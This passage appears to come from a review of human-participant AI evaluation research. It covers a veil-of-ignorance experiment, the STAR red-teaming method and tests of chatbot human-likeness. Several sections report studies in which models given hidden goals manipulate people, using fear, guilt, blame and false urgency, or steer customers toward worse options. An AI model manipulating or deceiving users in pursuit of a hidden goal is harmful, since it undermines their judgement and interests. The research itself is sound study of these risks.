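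In a trial using public data on Australia, they found that emergency stockpiles and the government's cybersecurity could be improved. They did not calculate an overall score, and they had difficulty judging the results because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. Because the approach measures a country's resilience, it avoids the problem of tracing harm to a particular system, but it also cannot show whether one model is more dangerous than another.

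*Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) uses the layers to tell the history of research on language processing. According to the paper, researchers mainly tested capabilities before the 1990s, then paid more attention to human interaction, and have had to consider systemic impact since ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues use this history to argue that developers should preserve disagreements between the people who rate a model's answers, because averaging the ratings hides real differences in values. They apply the framework more loosely than Weidinger and her co-authors, who insisted that the layers have no chronological order. Weidinger and her co-authors also counted most tests of biased output as capability tests, whereas Xu and colleagues place work on bias under human interaction.

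Weidinger's 2026 work on manipulation applies the human interaction layer more directly, because it tests whether a model changes what people believe and do.

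## Experiments and tests with human participants

In a DeepMind experiment in 2023, before the manipulation study, Weidinger and seven colleagues asked members of the public to choose a rule for an AI system.

### Choosing a rule behind the veil of ignorance

Developers who want an AI system to follow human values have to decide whose values it should follow. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) used a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls to look for a fair way to choose. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains that people behind Rawls's veil agree on principles for their society without knowing their own status, race, gender, assets, abilities or psychological dispositions, so nobody can choose principles that favour themselves. Rawls thought they would give priority to the worst-off,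 while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever produced the most benefit overall.

In the experiment, each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees for a cash bonus. The other three were computer programs, although the instructions usually presented them as people. The four fields ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant could add to the harvest. The participant chose a rule for the assistant, either to collect trees for the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping the players with the best fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and the rest found out only afterwards.

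Weidinger and her co-authors ran five versions of the experiment with 2,508 UK residents in total, and excluded those who failed a comprehension test, leaving 2,101. In the first four versions, participants who did not know their field were more likely to help the worst-off. In the first, not knowing multiplied the odds of this choice (the chance of making it divided by the chance of not making it) by 9.3. That version was small, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6. The estimates from the two large versions, 2.6 and 2.2, are more reliable.

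The effect persisted when participants played a real-time video game instead of reading about the harvest, and when they knew the other players were bots. It was no longer significant in the fifth study, where the rules appeared only as bar charts labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B". Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a description in words to reason morally about a rule. The phrase "most disadvantaged" may also have contributed to the effect, since a rule described that way is hard to vote against when you have no interest of your own to protect.

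After the harvest, participants learned of a new field and said which rule they would choose next time. The most informative answers came from participants whose first choice would now cost them money. Among them, in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept to that choice, compared with 30% of those who had made it knowing their field. Most of those who had chosen the largest harvest switched, whether or not they had been behind the veil. However, the extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost no money by keeping to their first choice.

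Participants also explained their choices. In the first study, whether they mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political views for less than 3%. This counts against the theory that people behind a veil are only protecting themselves from the worst outcome. But participants wrote their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just picked the rule that favors the disadvantaged will naturally call it fair.

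Weidinger and colleagues accept that experiments cannot settle which principle is right for AI, but they think the results can inform the answer. They defend the veil of ignorance by arguing that it is impartial, that people stand by what they choose behind it, and that people's politics make little difference to their choices.

There are good reasons not to draw broader conclusions from the experiment. It hid only participants' field from them, whereas Rawls's veil hides nearly everything about a person. Participants also had only two rules to choose from. In some earlier experiments, people preferred a mixed rule that guaranteed everyone a minimum and then maximised the total. A 2019 study by Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman found that reasoning behind a veil favours the greater good, so the procedure does not lead to the same principle in every situation. Even Rawls's own principles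 may not apply here. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes that philosophers disagree about whether they cover private companies, which build most AI systems.

The results therefore support the veil of ignorance as a procedure more than they support the principle of favouring the worst-off. A company or public body could use the veil to reduce self-interest when people choose rules for an AI system, without assuming that they will choose that principle.

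### Organising red teaming

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) designed *STAR*, a red-teaming method in which people test and judge a model, to solve two problems. Testers who are free to try anything tend to return to familiar weaknesses and leave others unexamined. People also often disagree about whether a reply is harmful, especially when it concerns a group that only some of them belong to.

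Software wrote each tester's instructions from a template to spread the testing evenly. The template had up to five parts: which rule of the company's content policy to test, how hard to push the model, what kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's own choosing and, for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a Google model this way. Because the software combined the parts at random, the researchers could work out which combinations led to failures. Neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference, but the model was more likely to produce stereotypes or hate about some groups of non-white women, which separate tests for race and gender would have missed.

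Medical professionals judged the conversations about medicine, fact-checkers judged those about public affairs, and members of a demographic group judged those about their own group. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings in writing. If the ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then rated it and explained why. The researchers kept all three ratings. Raters typically disagreed about whether a fictional story can promote a stereotype, and whether the tester was to blame for tricking the model.

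Matching changed the judgements slightly. Members of the targeted group judged that the hate speech rule had been broken in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could be due to chance. The paper gives the outsiders' combined rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another. Neither figure is consistent with 41% on both rules, so the overall gap is probably only a few percentage points.

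Judges from the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while other judges more often objected when the model did not challenge a user's prejudiced remark. The better argument for giving members of the group the decision is moral, because they are the people the remark would hurt. A higher rate of objections does not show that they are more accurate. Matching the testers to the targeted group did not significantly change how often they succeeded.

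The study covered one model, in English, and defined groups only by race and gender. Weidinger and colleagues compared their dataset's coverage with that of two earlier red-teaming datasets, but these had different aims, so the comparison is not a controlled test of the method. Structured instructions can cover a chosen area evenly, but they do not ensure that it is the right area. None of the three datasets closely matched the conversations that real users had flagged, many of which were about advice or computer code.

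### Chatbots that seem human

People can also check whether an automated test measures anything real. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) tested four models from 2024 for 14 human-like behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have a body. Another model played the user in 960 conversations with each, and three more models labelled nearly all of the behaviours. In all four models, the most common behaviours were building a relationship with the user and using "I". For nine behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the opening reply, so a single-question test would often miss them.

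The researchers, including Weidinger, then had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro instructed to be either very human-like or much less so. Participants rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. This is good evidence that the behaviours together affect how people see a chatbot. It does not show which behaviours matter, or whether people would notice the much smaller differences between the four original models. The simulated conversations were also only five exchanges long and all in English.

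### Testing for harmful manipulation

The 2026 study went further by measuring changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They distinguish process harm from outcome harm. The process is harmful in itself because it undermines the person's judgement, while harm from the outcome depends on whether the manipulation works and whether the change is bad for the person. They measure process harm by propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and outcome harm by efficacy, which is how far it changes beliefs or behaviour.

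The study included nine experiments with 10,101 participants, of whom 3,590 were in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health. About a third of participants read six cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, and the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Under "explicit steering", the model was instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", it was not given these tactics and was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

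Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. If they already leaned towards the goal or were neutral, the researchers counted the belief as strengthened when it moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. If participants leaned the other way, the researchers checked whether those participants changed sides.

Participants then had two chances to act, one of which cost money. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra bonus on their investment plan. In the health experiments, they could ask to consult an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, investment funds and supplements were invented.

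The table compares the model with the cards. Each cell gives the odds ratio for explicit steering, then for non-explicit steering. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a dagger marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46† / 1.39† | 4.76† / 3.53† | 1.04 / 0.73† |
| Changed sides | 2.10† / 1.83† | 3.44† / 3.05† | 1.42† / 0.79 |
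| Commitment in principle | 1.34† / 1.25† | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52† / 1.38† | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In finance, 65% of those who initially leaned against the explicitly steered model's goal changed sides, compared with 35% of those who read cards. Effects on behaviour were smaller. About 40% of participants signed the petition after explicit steering and 34% after the cards. In finance, 62% staked their extra bonus after explicit steering, compared with 52% after the cards. In health, the model had no significant effect on either action.

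These ratios depend heavily on how persuasive the cards were. The cards strengthened 17% of beliefs in finance but 58% in health, where they looked like reviews from a focus group. The explicitly steered model strengthened 49% in finance and 59% in health. So the model looks weakest in health, compared with the cards, partly because the cards there were strong. The model may also have performed worse on health, since participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive there. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have made it stick closely to its instructions.

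Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want researchers to measure how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. The result will also depend on which conventional tools the researchers choose for comparison.

The Indian results differed from the British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves or their money, although their beliefs strengthened less often. But these comparisons combined participants who chatted with AI and participants who read cards. The differences may therefore reflect how readily people in each country sign, donate or buy, and are not good evidence that people in one country are more vulnerable to AI.

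### Why more manipulation did not mean more influence

An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and blaming another group. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two versions did about equally well on all four policy outcomes.

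One likely reason is that the model could persuade people without manipulating them. Both versions argued for the same goal, and the efficacy measure counts any change of mind, including one prompted by a sound argument. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the amount of factual information was one of the main things that made AI persuasive. A model that uses a reply to make someone feel guilty may have less room for facts.

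Blaming another group and raising doubts about other people or institutions were associated with more belief change, while appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less. These opposite associations can cancel out when all tactics are counted together. The correlations do not prove that appeals to fear and guilt backfire, because the model may have used them when a participant was already resisting. No tactic was significantly associated with participants' behavior.

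Measurement error is a third possible reason. The AI judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but on a harder set it matched ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time. Such errors would make any real link between tactics and outcomes harder to detect.

The finding is also limited because the researchers counted tactics in conversations with participants only for public policy. In health, explicit steering had a larger effect than non-explicit steering on both beliefs, and in finance it strengthened more beliefs. Propensity may therefore predict efficacy in some settings. The experiment also had no group that talked to a neutral model, so it cannot separate the effect of manipulation from that of a one-sided conversation.

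### Objections to research with participants

The most obvious objection is that the settings were artificial. Participants risked a few dollars at most, on choices about things that did not exist, and gave their final views straight after a short chat. In the policy experiments they could not leave the browser window, so they could not look anything up or ask a friend. The experiments may overstate manipulation, because real decisions allow more checking, or understate it, because a chatbot that someone has confided in for months could have much more influence. In Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes the study's methods as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world" but adds that the results do not necessarily predict behaviour there.

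Consent is a harder problem, because people who know that a chatbot will try to manipulate them will be on their guard. The researchers therefore used cover stories, such as a trial of a new investment platform. Afterwards, they explained the deception in a video and text, followed by a compulsory quiz. DeepMind's ethics committee, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. Since researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm, they have to study milder versions of what worries them most. King writes that the company is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes cases, including conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

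For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents ranked lack of time as the biggest barrier to research with people, followed by lack of money. One interviewee put the cost of a planned study at $300,000, while another said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. In every field compared, researchers valued research with people more than they practised it. Some interviewees thought existing experiments were badly designed, and Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", which means adding participants to make a study look valid.

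Models also change faster than researchers can run large experiments. The 2026 results are for Gemini 3 Pro, but by November Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) were testing newer models, such as Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They gave 15 models a hidden sales goal and collected 619,600 replies to simulated customers. Fourteen models pursued the goal, but GPT-6.1 Sol did so in at most 2.1% of replies. Differences this large make one model's results a poor guide to how the next will behave.

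Making experiments easier to repeat is part of the answer. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run randomised trials of AI, and recommends shared task libraries and testing systems that track versions. Google DeepMind has published the materials for its manipulation experiments, so others can run them on newer models.

Automated tests can fill some of the gaps between experiments but are a poor substitute for them. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated ones, the share of manipulative replies roughly doubled, to 64.5% and 22.3%. They attribute the increase mainly to differences in how real and simulated people talk to the model. A simulated customer also cannot show whether a real one would take the bad offer. An experiment that Jiang and colleagues cite suggests that many would. Advisers built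 on GPT-4o with a hidden objective raised participants' odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, and participants still rated them as helpful.

Experiments with people can also show whether a safeguard works. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a chatbot tried to move participants towards a negative belief. Without warnings, their views shifted by an average of 15.3 points out of 100. When the interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation, the average shift was 3.3 points. Individual results varied widely in both groups, so some people's views probably shifted a lot despite the warnings.
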